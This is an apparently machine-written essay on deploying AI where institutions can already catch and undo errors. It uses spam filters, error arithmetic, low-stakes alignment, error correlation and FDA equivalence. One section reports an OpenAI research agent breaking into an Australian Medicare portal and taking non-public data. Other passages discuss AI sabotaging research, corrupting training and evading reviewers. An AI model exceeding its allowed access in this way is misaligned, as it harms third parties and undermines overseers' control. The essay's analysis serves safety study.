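# Deploying AI where institutions already know how to handle its errors

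## How institutions absorb errors, and the case for placing AI there

Organisations that make many decisions get some wrong, and most have standing ways of handling those errors, such as junk-mail folders, second readings of X-rays, appeals courts and refunds. Supporters of one proposal for deploying artificial intelligence safely want to build on these arrangements. They would use AI first for work where its failures look like errors an institution already handles, and hold it back from work where one failure does lasting damage.

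Error absorption is an institution's ability to notice an error, contain it, undo it, compensate for it and learn from it before it does lasting harm. The institution's correction process is the people and procedures that do this. A legacy error is one the institution was already making and handling before it brought in AI.

The idea that errors are normal is much older than AI. *It is time to talk about people* applies the work of the psychologist James Reason to health care. His "system approach" starts from the premise that people are fallible and even the best organisations should expect mistakes, and it has investigators look at the barriers around the person who slipped as well as at the person. Psychologists who study organisations also distinguish error prevention, or trying to work faultlessly, from error management, or reducing the bad consequences of errors and getting some good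 out of them. Earlier research had credited error management with several benefits, but according to *Behind the wheel* (2017), weak methods left it unclear which of the two strategies had produced the effects.

### One misfiled email

In March 2014 a Florida trial court ordered the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority to pay attorneys' fees, which LMICK's *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal* puts as high as $1,000,000. The court clerk emailed the order to the authority's law firm, Odom & Barlow, on 20 March. The firm's spam filter apparently marked the email as junk and deleted it. The firm missed the deadline to appeal.

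Recovering from an error depends on detecting it, as Blavier (2005) wrote in *Ergonomics*. Gmail makes detection fairly easy. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* explains that suspected junk stays in a Spam folder for 30 days, with a warning at the top of each message saying why it is there. Stony Brook University's *Moving a Gmail Message Out of Trash or Spam* recommends that staff and students check the folder for good mail. The firm Odom & Barlow had no such folder to check because it had set its filter to delete suspected spam silently, according to Midpage's *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017). The clerk's logs showed a normal delivery with no bounce message, so neither the firm nor the clerk had any sign that something was wrong.

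A quarantine folder also contains the error, since the damage is limited to one unread email while the message sits there. Clicking "Not spam" returns the message to the inbox but does not undo whatever happened in the meantime. Gmail keeps spam for 30 days, about as long as the authority had to appeal. A lawyer who checked such a folder every week would have found the order with time to spare, but one who checked only on the last day might have recovered the email too late to appeal.

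The courts can remedy some errors of this kind. A Florida rule lets a judge reopen a judgment for mistake or excusable neglect, and the firm asked the judge to reissue the order so that the deadline would restart. The judge refused after hearing testimony from computer experts, and an appeals court agreed in August 2017. According to The Law for Lawyers Today, the reasoning was that the firm had received the order, just as if someone had put a paper copy in its mailbox.

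The last step is learning from the error. When Gmail users remove from Spam a message they had reported themselves, Google stops sending that sender's later mail there. A filter that deletes mail silently leaves its owner no mistakes to review. Odom & Barlow's former IT consultant had advised against the setting, but the firm rejected the advice. Other lawyers benefited instead. ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure* reports that people were citing the decision as a cautionary tale. The same misfiling would have briefly annoyed a Gmail user, and a more accurate filter would have made the firm's loss less likely but no less severe.

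### Five conditions

Absorption works only under certain conditions, and an AI deployment can meet some of them while failing others.

1. Someone notices the errors in time.
2. Each error does limited harm.
3. Someone can undo each error.
4. The errors are nearly independent of one another.
5. They arrive within correction capacity, the number of errors a correction process can handle in a given time without a growing backlog.

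"In time" is the hardest part of the first condition to meet. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents (systems that take actions for a user), separates several things that can go wrong after an error: nobody notices it before it affects the next action, it can no longer be stopped, an attempt to stop it does not restore human control, or the people affected cannot reverse it or obtain a remedy. The time before an action takes effect largely determines whether users can prevent harm or only respond to it. More autonomous agents tend to shorten that time, because some hand back control only once a consequential action is under way or finished.

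Limited harm and reversibility often go together, though they are separate properties. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine-learning engineering, gives examples of both reversible and irreversible mistakes. If a smart thermostat picks the wrong temperature, the occupant can change it. A company that automatically selects and ships clothes can make its mistakes reversible by offering free returns. A train collision can cause deaths, which are irreversible, as well as structural damage that money can repair.

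Most correction processes stack one imperfect check on another, so it matters whether the checks fail independently. James Reason pictured them as slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm getting through only when they line up. Suppose two reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error one time in a hundred. If the second reviewer overlooks exactly what the first does, one error in ten still gets through and the second review catches nothing more. *Planning for Mistakes* contrasts steel axles, which break largely independently of one another, with copies of a program, which all fail on the same inputs. Different models trained on the same data also tend to make similar mistakes.

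The last condition is that cases arrive no faster than the institution can settle them. An appeals team that can settle 250 cases a week can keep up with 200 a week indefinitely. If 300 arrive each week, it falls behind by 50 a week, and after ten weeks 500 people are waiting, even though each reviewer is working as well as before.

### Counting errors and harm

A false positive is a case that a system flags and should have left alone. A false negative is one that it should have flagged and missed. Precision is the share of flagged items that it flagged correctly. Take an invented filter and 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam:

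| | Spam | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9 (false positives) | 99 |
| Let through | 10 (false negatives) | 891 | 901 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The filter makes 19 errors in 1,000 decisions, an error rate of 1.9 per cent. Of the 99 messages it flags, 90 are spam, so its precision is about 91 per cent. Precision depends on how common the target is. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were spam, the same filter would catch 9 of them and flag about 10 legitimate ones, and its precision would drop below one half. The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful, so designers of spam filters treat losing a legitimate message as much worse than letting an advertisement through.

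A basic account of the harm from a stream of decisions multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = decisions × error rate × share not caught × harm per uncaught error

Out of 100,000 messages, the hypothetical filter would flag about 900 legitimate ones. If recipients check their junk folders and overlook a tenth of these, they lose 90 messages. At an assumed $50 each, the loss is $4,500. If flagged mail is instead deleted without notice, all 900 are lost, at a cost of $45,000, even though the filter and its error rate are the same.

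The third term gets less attention than the second, and AI developers can change it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) compares systems that issue formal determinations, such as whether to uphold an earlier decision or send it back. The paper's own system got two cases wrong and sent both to a human reviewer before the decisions took effect. Two baseline systems made five and six errors and flagged none of them. The comparison shows whether errors were sent to review, but a reviewer may still approve them.

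*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find payment errors in SNAP, the United States' food-assistance programme. It assumes that AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it could detect and that staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors it flags, so 64 per cent of detectable errors are fixed. Weak review does as much damage as weak detection in the simulation. Lowering either figure to 60 per cent reduces the share fixed to 48 per cent, and in both cases 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target through AI-only review. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises that number to 24 or 25, because staff can then find errors that the AI missed. In every scenario one flag in five is false, so reviewers also have to check some cases that contain no errors.

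The formula gives an average and treats its four terms as independent, but in practice they affect one another. When errors exceed correction capacity, a larger share goes uncaught. If errors are correlated, so that 900 occur in one afternoon instead of over a year, the expected total may not change, but the worst day gets worse, and reviewers who face them all at once will probably miss more.

### The case for putting AI where institutions expect errors

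In *How to deploy AI safely*, Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, regards error as intrinsic to how AI works and advises against using AI where a process needs the right answer every time. But engineers know how to build reliable systems out of components that routinely err, he writes, because people are such components and we have been building with them for millennia. He suggests imagining a room full of well-intentioned but inexperienced new hires in the AI's place, then adding whatever checks one would give them. He would send a random sample of decisions to several reviewers and pass disagreements and high-impact cases to more experienced people, rather than put a human at every stage.

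If an AI system really does fit into such a place, there are three advantages. The safeguards already exist, with staff who know how to run them. The institution also knows from experience roughly how much harm its errors do, so it can compare the new system with its own record instead of with perfection. And feedback is quick. A customer who receives the wrong parcel complains that week, so the operator learns where the system fails while the damage is still small.

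Where AI is deployed can matter more than the model. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) reviewed 774 cases of AI use, 261 of them harmful, and asked whether each idea would consistently or frequently add risk compared with what was there before. They compared two systems from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that both use public administrative records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment, so a false positive can contribute to separating a family unjustly and a false negative can leave a child in danger. Hello Baby uses its prediction to offer support to families with newborns. If it wrongly flags a family, the family receives an unnecessary offer, which it may decline, and a family it misses can still use the services open to everyone. Saxena and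 colleagues conclude that Hello Baby creates value with only moderate accuracy, while the screening tool needs an accuracy that its data probably cannot support. They judged the screening tool in hindsight, after it had drawn heavy criticism, but their comparison holds the county and the type of data fixed while the harm from an error changes.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an existing safeguard will catch a new kind of mistake. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, begin from the same history as Zunger. Casinos rotate their dealers because people err when they repeat a task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterward. These safeguards suit human mistakes, which cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance.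 Schneier and Sanders found none of these patterns in language models, which made errors at seemingly random points and stated them as confidently as correct answers. A supervisor who relies on hesitation as a sign of error would have no warning of these mistakes.

They were describing the models of January 2025, and some of their examples, such as a model that might propose that cabbages eat goats, are now out of date. They also noted that models resemble people in some ways, such as being sensitive to the wording of a question, an effect survey researchers know well. They concluded that old safeguards will catch human-like AI errors and that developers could train models to make more intelligible mistakes. Other errors need new checks, such as asking a model the same question many times in different words, which a human employee would not tolerate. Whether a given system's errors are mostly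 human-like has to be measured by formally comparing them with the human errors they replace.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Developers often train models on human approval, which removes the mistakes that human judges can see, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI that does safety research, where quality is unusually hard to judge, and the effect should be weaker where wrong answers soon become apparent. Still, the same training can lower the error rate and raise the share of errors that go uncaught.

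These safeguards can also change. Peer reviewers have passed fraudulent papers and banks have failed under supervision, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes, and institutions rebuilt those checks after each failure. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) raises the possibility that deploying AI will erode the means by which people detect, contest and correct errors. If an institution adopts AI because it has good reviewers, then lets them go to save money, it loses the safeguard that justified using AI.

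### Low-stakes alignment

AI researchers have made a related formal argument about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) proposed first studying the case in which no small number of decisions matters much, and what counts is average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the world changes and the system starts to do badly, its developers train it on the new cases and it adapts. Because each decision matters little, the mistakes it makes while adapting do little harm in total.

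Let T be the number of decisions, ρ (rho) the largest loss any single decision can cause, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take a result into account. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of ρk√T. The product ρk is roughly the damage that can occur before retraining. Because the total loss grows with the square root of T, the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. The most that T decisions could lose is ρT, and the bound is a fraction k/√T of that, ignoring constants. With a delay of 100 decisions, the bound is no lower than the maximum possible loss after 10,000 decisions, but it falls to 10 per cent of the maximum after a million and 1 per cent after a hundred million.

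Christiano splits the total loss into one piece per decision. Each piece is the gap between what the model did and what an aligned model would have done at that moment, assuming all later decisions are aligned. The pieces add up to the total loss, so a training method that keeps their sum low keeps the total low. Standard theory guarantees this for convex problems, where the error surface is shaped like a single bowl. Neural network training is not convex, and Christiano offers only heuristic reasons to expect a similar result there.

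The argument depends on detecting bad decisions, because it assumes a training objective that scores them as bad. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the true value of every decision, and that the value of some may not become clear for years. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the effect of imperfect scoring. It considers training that leaves a fraction ε′ of answers wrong, which adds a second term, ρε′T, to the bound. This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. More training data reduces the first kind of loss but not the second.

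It also depends on reversibility, so nothing irreparable can be allowed to happen within the k decisions before retraining. In particular, no AI system can be able to quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources. Christiano did not think low stakes meant safety. He wrote that even in a world where every large change has to happen slowly, things could still deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand."

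Buhl and colleagues try to rule out such a build-up in one setting, an AI research agent inside a sealed data centre. They assume the worst of every error, estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research, and require an error rate low enough that the agent stays below that number in any one run. Operators reset the data centre between runs so that errors cannot accumulate. The researchers still do not think current techniques would make the argument strong.

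Retraining does only part of the work of a correction process, because it changes only future decisions. A family wrongly refused a benefit in March gets nothing from a model that improves in April, and a bound on total loss can be met even if the whole loss falls on them rather than being spread across everyone. Somebody still has to find the family's file, reverse the decision and pay the arrears.

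## How to tell whether AI errors are the same kind as the old ones

The simplest way to decide whether an AI should take over a task is to compare its error rate with that of the people now doing the work. By this argument, the institution should use the AI if it makes fewer mistakes, even if it is imperfect. Meta argues similarly when it says its AI makes fewer mistakes than its human content reviewers.

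Suppose an office decides a million claims a year and its staff get 3 per cent of them wrong, while a well-tested AI system would get 1 per cent wrong. Each year the office waits to adopt the system, 20,000 more people get a wrong decision. They are easy to overlook because their wrong decisions come from the ordinary process, and nobody opens an inquiry into that.

In 2022 the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton criticised rules on human review for implying that whenever a person and a machine disagree, the person is right. If a driver has fallen asleep at the wheel, the car's decision should prevail. The firm also pointed to decisions whose error rate nobody can measure. When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it cannot tell whether its staff or its software made the better refusals.

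Even where both error rates are known, a lower average does not show that the existing safeguards will work. Suppose two systems each decide 100,000 benefit claims and get 1,000 wrong, an error rate of 1 per cent. The first spreads its errors evenly over all claimants. The second makes all its errors on a group of 2,000 people whose payslips come in an unusual format, so it gets half of that group's claims wrong. An auditor who checks 500 random decisions from each system should find about five errors in each, and will see the difference only by also recording who the claimants were. In the second system, all five errors will come from a group that makes up 2 per cent of claimants, which would almost never happen by chance.

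The remedies differ too. A claimant whom the first system wrongly refuses can apply again, with a 99 per cent chance of a correct decision. Under the second system, the same payslip will probably produce the same refusal. People in the group may hear from one another that applying is pointless and give up, so appeals would fall while the errors continued. One advantage of concentrated errors is that they probably share a cause. Once somebody finds it, the office can fix the fault and look up everyone it affected.

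### Six points of comparison

An institution can compare AI errors with its old errors on six points to tell whether they are the same kind. The examples below are invented and set in the same benefits office.

| Point | What to compare | A difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Errors per decision, with false positives and false negatives counted separately | Staff mostly pay people who do not qualify; the AI mostly refuses people who do |
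| Severity | The harm from a typical error and from the worst one | A clerk underpays by $10; the AI stops the payment altogether |
| Visibility to a checker | The share of errors that reviewers spot | A clerk leaves a box blank; the AI fills it with a plausible figure |
| Who is affected | The error rate within each group | Clerks err on all kinds of claim; the AI errs on one payslip format |
| Cause | What went wrong, and what would put it right | A tired clerk recovers overnight; a software fault continues until someone repairs it |
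| Dependence on other errors | How often errors occur together or pass a second check | Two clerks overlook different things; two copies of a model overlook the same thing |

The office should run both processes on the same cases and have someone establish the right answers separately. Its files are a poor guide to the human error rate because they contain only the mistakes that somebody caught. To measure how easily reviewers spot each kind of error, the office can slip known examples of both, unlabelled, into a reviewer's ordinary queue and count how many of each the reviewer finds.

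Dependence between errors is what a pilot project is most likely to miss, because a pilot usually tests one model by itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time under random guessing. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. An office that buys a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects, and buying better models does not necessarily help.

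### Measuring whether two judges fail on the same cases

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which compares two decision makers case by case. It adapts a statistic known as Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

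Agreement here means that both judges are right about a case or both are wrong. Two accurate judges will often agree because both are usually right, so the formula subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each judge is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If their observed agreement is 0.96, then κ is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78.

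It helps to turn this back into cases. Out of 100, each judge gets ten wrong:

| Errors the judges share, out of ten each | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

At a κ of 0.78, the judges share eight of their ten errors. If one decides cases and the other checks them, the checker will be right about only two of the ten cases the first got wrong. If κ is zero, the checker will be right about nine. The judges' accuracy is the same in every row.

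Geirhos and his co-authors used the measure on object recognition. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Sixteen image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. Some pictures were only outlines or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these mixed pictures, the average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and a widely used network, ResNet-50, it was 0.068, barely above chance. A network designed to imitate the primate visual system had a similar κ with people, 0.066, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. At these values, the two 90-per-cent judges in the table would share four errors if both were people, fewer than two if one were a person and the other a network, and more than seven if they were the two networks.

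Those networks are long out of date, but the method still works on anything that gives right and wrong answers. However, it ignores how much harm an error does. It also counts two judges as agreeing when both are wrong in different ways, which is why Kim and colleagues looked at whether models chose the same wrong answer. And an office with a low error rate would need many thousands of cases before it could rely on the result. If two judges each err once in a hundred cases, a test of 1,000 cases contains about ten errors from each, and one more shared error raises κ by about 0.1.

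### People and current models

Much more recently, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 questions of the sort that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The human answers came from 35,613 judgements by 416 people. Panels of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the model 65.3 per cent. The panel alone was right on 12.7 per cent of the questions, and the model alone on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time.

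These figures imply a κ of about 0.39, so the panels and the model shared far more errors than they would by chance, but each could still correct many of the other's. The errors of the two models tested, Sonnet and Google's Gemini, overlapped more with each other than with those of the human panels. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that both people and models find hard, so error rates would be lower in most offices, and the overlap might differ too.

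Human and AI errors overlap much more on some tasks than on others. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that they hardly overlapped on one dataset, Hidden Agenda, where the AI was better at detecting technical threats and people were better at detecting social manipulation. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between human and model errors. Prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from the human ones, such as telling a model to reason against the human view, turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

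Some AI errors resemble human ones. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) covers everyday problems about cause and effect in which changing one word changes the right answer. These changes led people and models to make similar mistakes. So the claim by Schneier and Sanders that AI mistakes follow a pattern of their own holds for some tasks but not others, and an institution cannot tell whether it holds for its own work by reading about work done elsewhere.

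### Should the errors be alike?

If an institution measures its AI's errors and finds that they closely resemble human ones, safeguards aimed at particular mistakes will work better. A form that rejects blank boxes will catch an AI that leaves boxes blank, and a supervisor who knows which claims confuse new staff will know which of the AI's decisions to reread. But a second human reader will help less, because people catch the most AI errors when the AI fails where people do not.

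Whether the institution should want similar errors therefore depends on which kind of safeguard it relies on and on how much harm the errors do. Debevoise & Plimpton imagined a dermatologist and a machine that are each 90 per cent accurate at recognising cancerous moles but make different mistakes. Because an unnecessary biopsy does little harm and a missed cancer can kill, the firm suggested a biopsy whenever either suspects cancer. Out of 100 cancers, one would go undetected if their misses were unrelated, and eight would if they shared eight of their ten misses. But different mistakes also mean more false alarms. Among 900 harmless moles, unrelated errors would lead to 171 unnecessary biopsies, and errors with the same eight-in-ten overlap would lead to 108.

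All of this assumes that the second reader judges the case afresh, and people often don't once they have seen the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues also tested people with help from a model, which in one version offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Without help, the panels were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. With help, that fell to 20.6 per cent. They did better with help on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. An institution that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had lost much of their value as a check. The researchers compared separate conditions and do not claim to have proved that the help caused the fall, though there was a similar fall, from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent, with a second form of help that used Gemini.

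Shi and colleagues also had little success using software to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two alone.

Using an AI as its own second reader raises the same problem. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models on clicking items in images and found that a second run of the same model repeated 64 to 83 per cent of the first run's errors. Comparing two runs of GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing it with a different model exposed 14. These numbers are small, but the gap is wide enough to matter to anyone planning to have a model check its own work.

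### Easy questions that models get wrong

A human supervisor usually assumes that someone who can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, and so spends little time checking the easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions where that assumption would fail, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the results are not error rates for everyday use.

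The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. They averaged 85.8 per cent on a stricter test, which required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. Small differences in accuracy on single tries became large ones on the stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter test.

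People and models found different types of question hard. Individual raters, working without calculators or other tools, got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, fewer than the best models, so an institution that looked only at the average would choose the model. But across question types, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the hardest tasks for the models. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers.

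A supervisor would have trouble predicting these failures. When a person gets one sum wrong, a teacher looks for mistakes in similar sums. But among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the other three in its family. When a model failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one and solved the other three on every try. Different models often failed the same question, as 15 of the 18 did in one family about spatial reasoning.

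The wrong answers were also hard to spot. In about 40 per cent of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of their failures, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Kelly and colleagues did not record how often the models hedged when they were right, so a reviewer cannot yet treat hedging as a sign of error.

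Repeating a question helps catch errors from some models but hardly helps with others. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9 per cent of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5 per cent right on all four, so it would repeat almost all of its remaining errors, and catching them requires another kind of check. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model tested, the figures were 83.6 and 52.6 per cent. Its answers change from one try to the next, so repeating a question would expose many of its errors.

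### Substantial equivalence

American medical device law has a formal test for whether a new technology fails in the old ways. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer tries to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first check that the two have the same intended use. If the technology differs, they check whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA guidance explains a "different question" as a significant concern that the new technology raises and the predicate did not.

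Reviewers decide whether a device raises different questions before they weigh its performance data, so a manufacturer cannot use good average performance to make up for a new kind of danger. A device that does raise them is not equivalent, however accurate it is, and has to take another route to market.

The FDA authorised several early AI devices through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. In February 2018 it authorised ContaCT, software from Viz.ai that looks for signs of a blocked large vessel in brain scans and alerts a specialist. The agency created a new category of device for it, with its own requirements for describing and testing the algorithm. Radiologists still read every scan, so if the software misses a stroke, the patient still goes through the ordinary process, and if it raises a false alarm, a specialist loses a few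 minutes. Two months later the agency authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a clinician having to interpret the image. No second reader checks the image, so if IDx-DR misses damage, the patient may go home believing there is none.

Once the FDA had created a category, later products could use the 510(k) route. Aidoc's BriefCase, which flags possible bleeding in the brain, was cleared in August 2018 with ContaCT as its predicate. The comparison is reasonable because both products move urgent scans forward, but comparing two AI devices shows little about whether either fails the way a radiologist does. A predicate's weaknesses can also carry over to later devices. The US Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the 510(k) process focused on equivalence rather than safety. An institution that borrows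 the test should use its own human process as the predicate and ask what could go wrong now that could not go wrong before.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government server, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of program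 files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

A human researcher with the same task might misread a table or use last year's figures, and an editor could catch either mistake by checking the report against its sources. A researcher who could not get the data would normally ask for it or do without. The agent went wrong in how it got its information, so an editor who checked only the figures could have found them all correct. On the six points, a low rate of wrong figures would not measure how severe this error was, and the error affected the staff who ran the portal, who had no part in the task and no reason to be checking it.

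Nobody stopped the breach or reported it at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff read the email the next day, twelve weeks after the breach, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September.

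A server that carries out instructions from strangers is an old kind of weakness, and the agency had an inbox for reports of such weaknesses and staff who knew how to confirm and fix them. But the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the government's incident processes were well designed and tested for malicious activity, but not designed to recognise or respond to a novel incident of this sort. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response, and called it "a new kind of cyber incident".

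The closest older error is a hack, but here the developer wrote to the victim afterwards and offered a briefing, which hackers don't usually do. Only the developer could have noticed the error early, because it had the records of what its agent had done, but it took almost two months to find the breach in them. PM&C recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report such behaviour within a fixed time.

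## Spam filtering, where errors are cheap and can be undone

Australian officials had no routine for handling the kind of error OpenAI's agent made, but email users have long checked their junk folders for messages the spam filter put there by mistake. How well this works depends on where the filter puts a message, and in 2025 and 2026 failures at Google and Microsoft sent mail to almost every place a filter can put it.

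### A message's route through the filter

The receiving server first checks whether a message comes from the address it gives. Heaton (2026), in *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC*, describes the three usual checks. SPF is a public list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign). DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC checks that one of these two matches the address in the From line and specifies what receiving servers should do with mail that fails. Together they catch forged addresses, but a spammer who registers a new domain can pass all three.

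A spam filter scores each message using signs such as its wording, its links and the sender's history. A simple filter treats each sign as separate evidence. Suppose half of incoming mail is spam, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a link to a website registered that week is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. A message with such a link has odds of 20 to 1, a 95 per cent probability of being spam. If the recipient has also written to the sender before, and that is ten times as common with legitimate mail, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Modern filters learn many more signs from data and allow for overlap between them, but they still compare a score with a threshold.

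One wrong input can outweigh everything else in a spam filter's score. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that in June and July 2024, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, flagged legitimate mail because it got the creation dates of some domains wrong.

A message below the threshold goes to the inbox. One above it can go to several places:

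| Where the message goes | What the recipient sees | Who can undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Junk folder | The message, on opening the folder | The recipient |
| Quarantine | Often nothing | Often only an administrator |
| Rejection | Nothing | The sender, who gets a bounce message and can resend |
| Silent deletion | Nothing | Nobody, unless the sender follows up |

Like Gmail users, people who use Outlook on the web can restore a message from the junk folder in a couple of clicks, as *Microsoft 365*, a help page from the school district RSD105, explains. Organisations also use quarantine, a holding area outside the mailbox, for mail they consider dangerous. When a message is quarantined by mistake, the sender and the recipient may both be unaware of it.

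### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability that a message is spam, C_fp the cost of a false positive and C_fn the cost of a false negative. Flagging the message does harm only if it is legitimate, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_fp. Letting it through does harm only if it is spam, at an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

which rearranges to

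p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If losing a legitimate message is 9 times as bad as receiving a spam one, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. The table gives the expected costs for three messages, counting one spam message in the inbox as a cost of 1:

| Probability of spam | Cost of letting it through | Cost of flagging at 9 to 1 | Cost of flagging at 99 to 1 |
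|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 14.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 4.95 |
| 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.045 | 0.495 |

At either ratio, the filter should let the first message through and flag the last. It should send the middle message to the junk folder at 9 to 1 and to the inbox at 99 to 1.

The harm done by a false positive depends partly on what happens to flagged mail. Suppose losing a legitimate message is 99 times as bad as letting a spam message through, but recipients rescue nine out of ten legitimate messages sent to the junk folder. Ignoring the time they spend looking, a false positive is then only 9.9 times as bad on average, and the threshold for flagging mail falls from 0.99 to about 0.91. A junk folder therefore makes the filter's mistakes less harmful and lets it catch more spam. An office that switches from filing suspected spam to deleting it should raise its threshold, and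 an email service that both files and rejects mail should require a higher probability of spam before rejecting a message.

A phishing message is meant to trick its reader into something like giving away a password, so missing one can do far more harm than missing an advertisement. If missing a phishing message is as bad as losing a legitimate one, the threshold drops to 0.5. Organisations also have good reason to keep suspected phishing where users cannot release it by mistake. Lowering the threshold and restricting release are each reasonable, but together they can make the filter's least certain decisions some of the hardest to undo.

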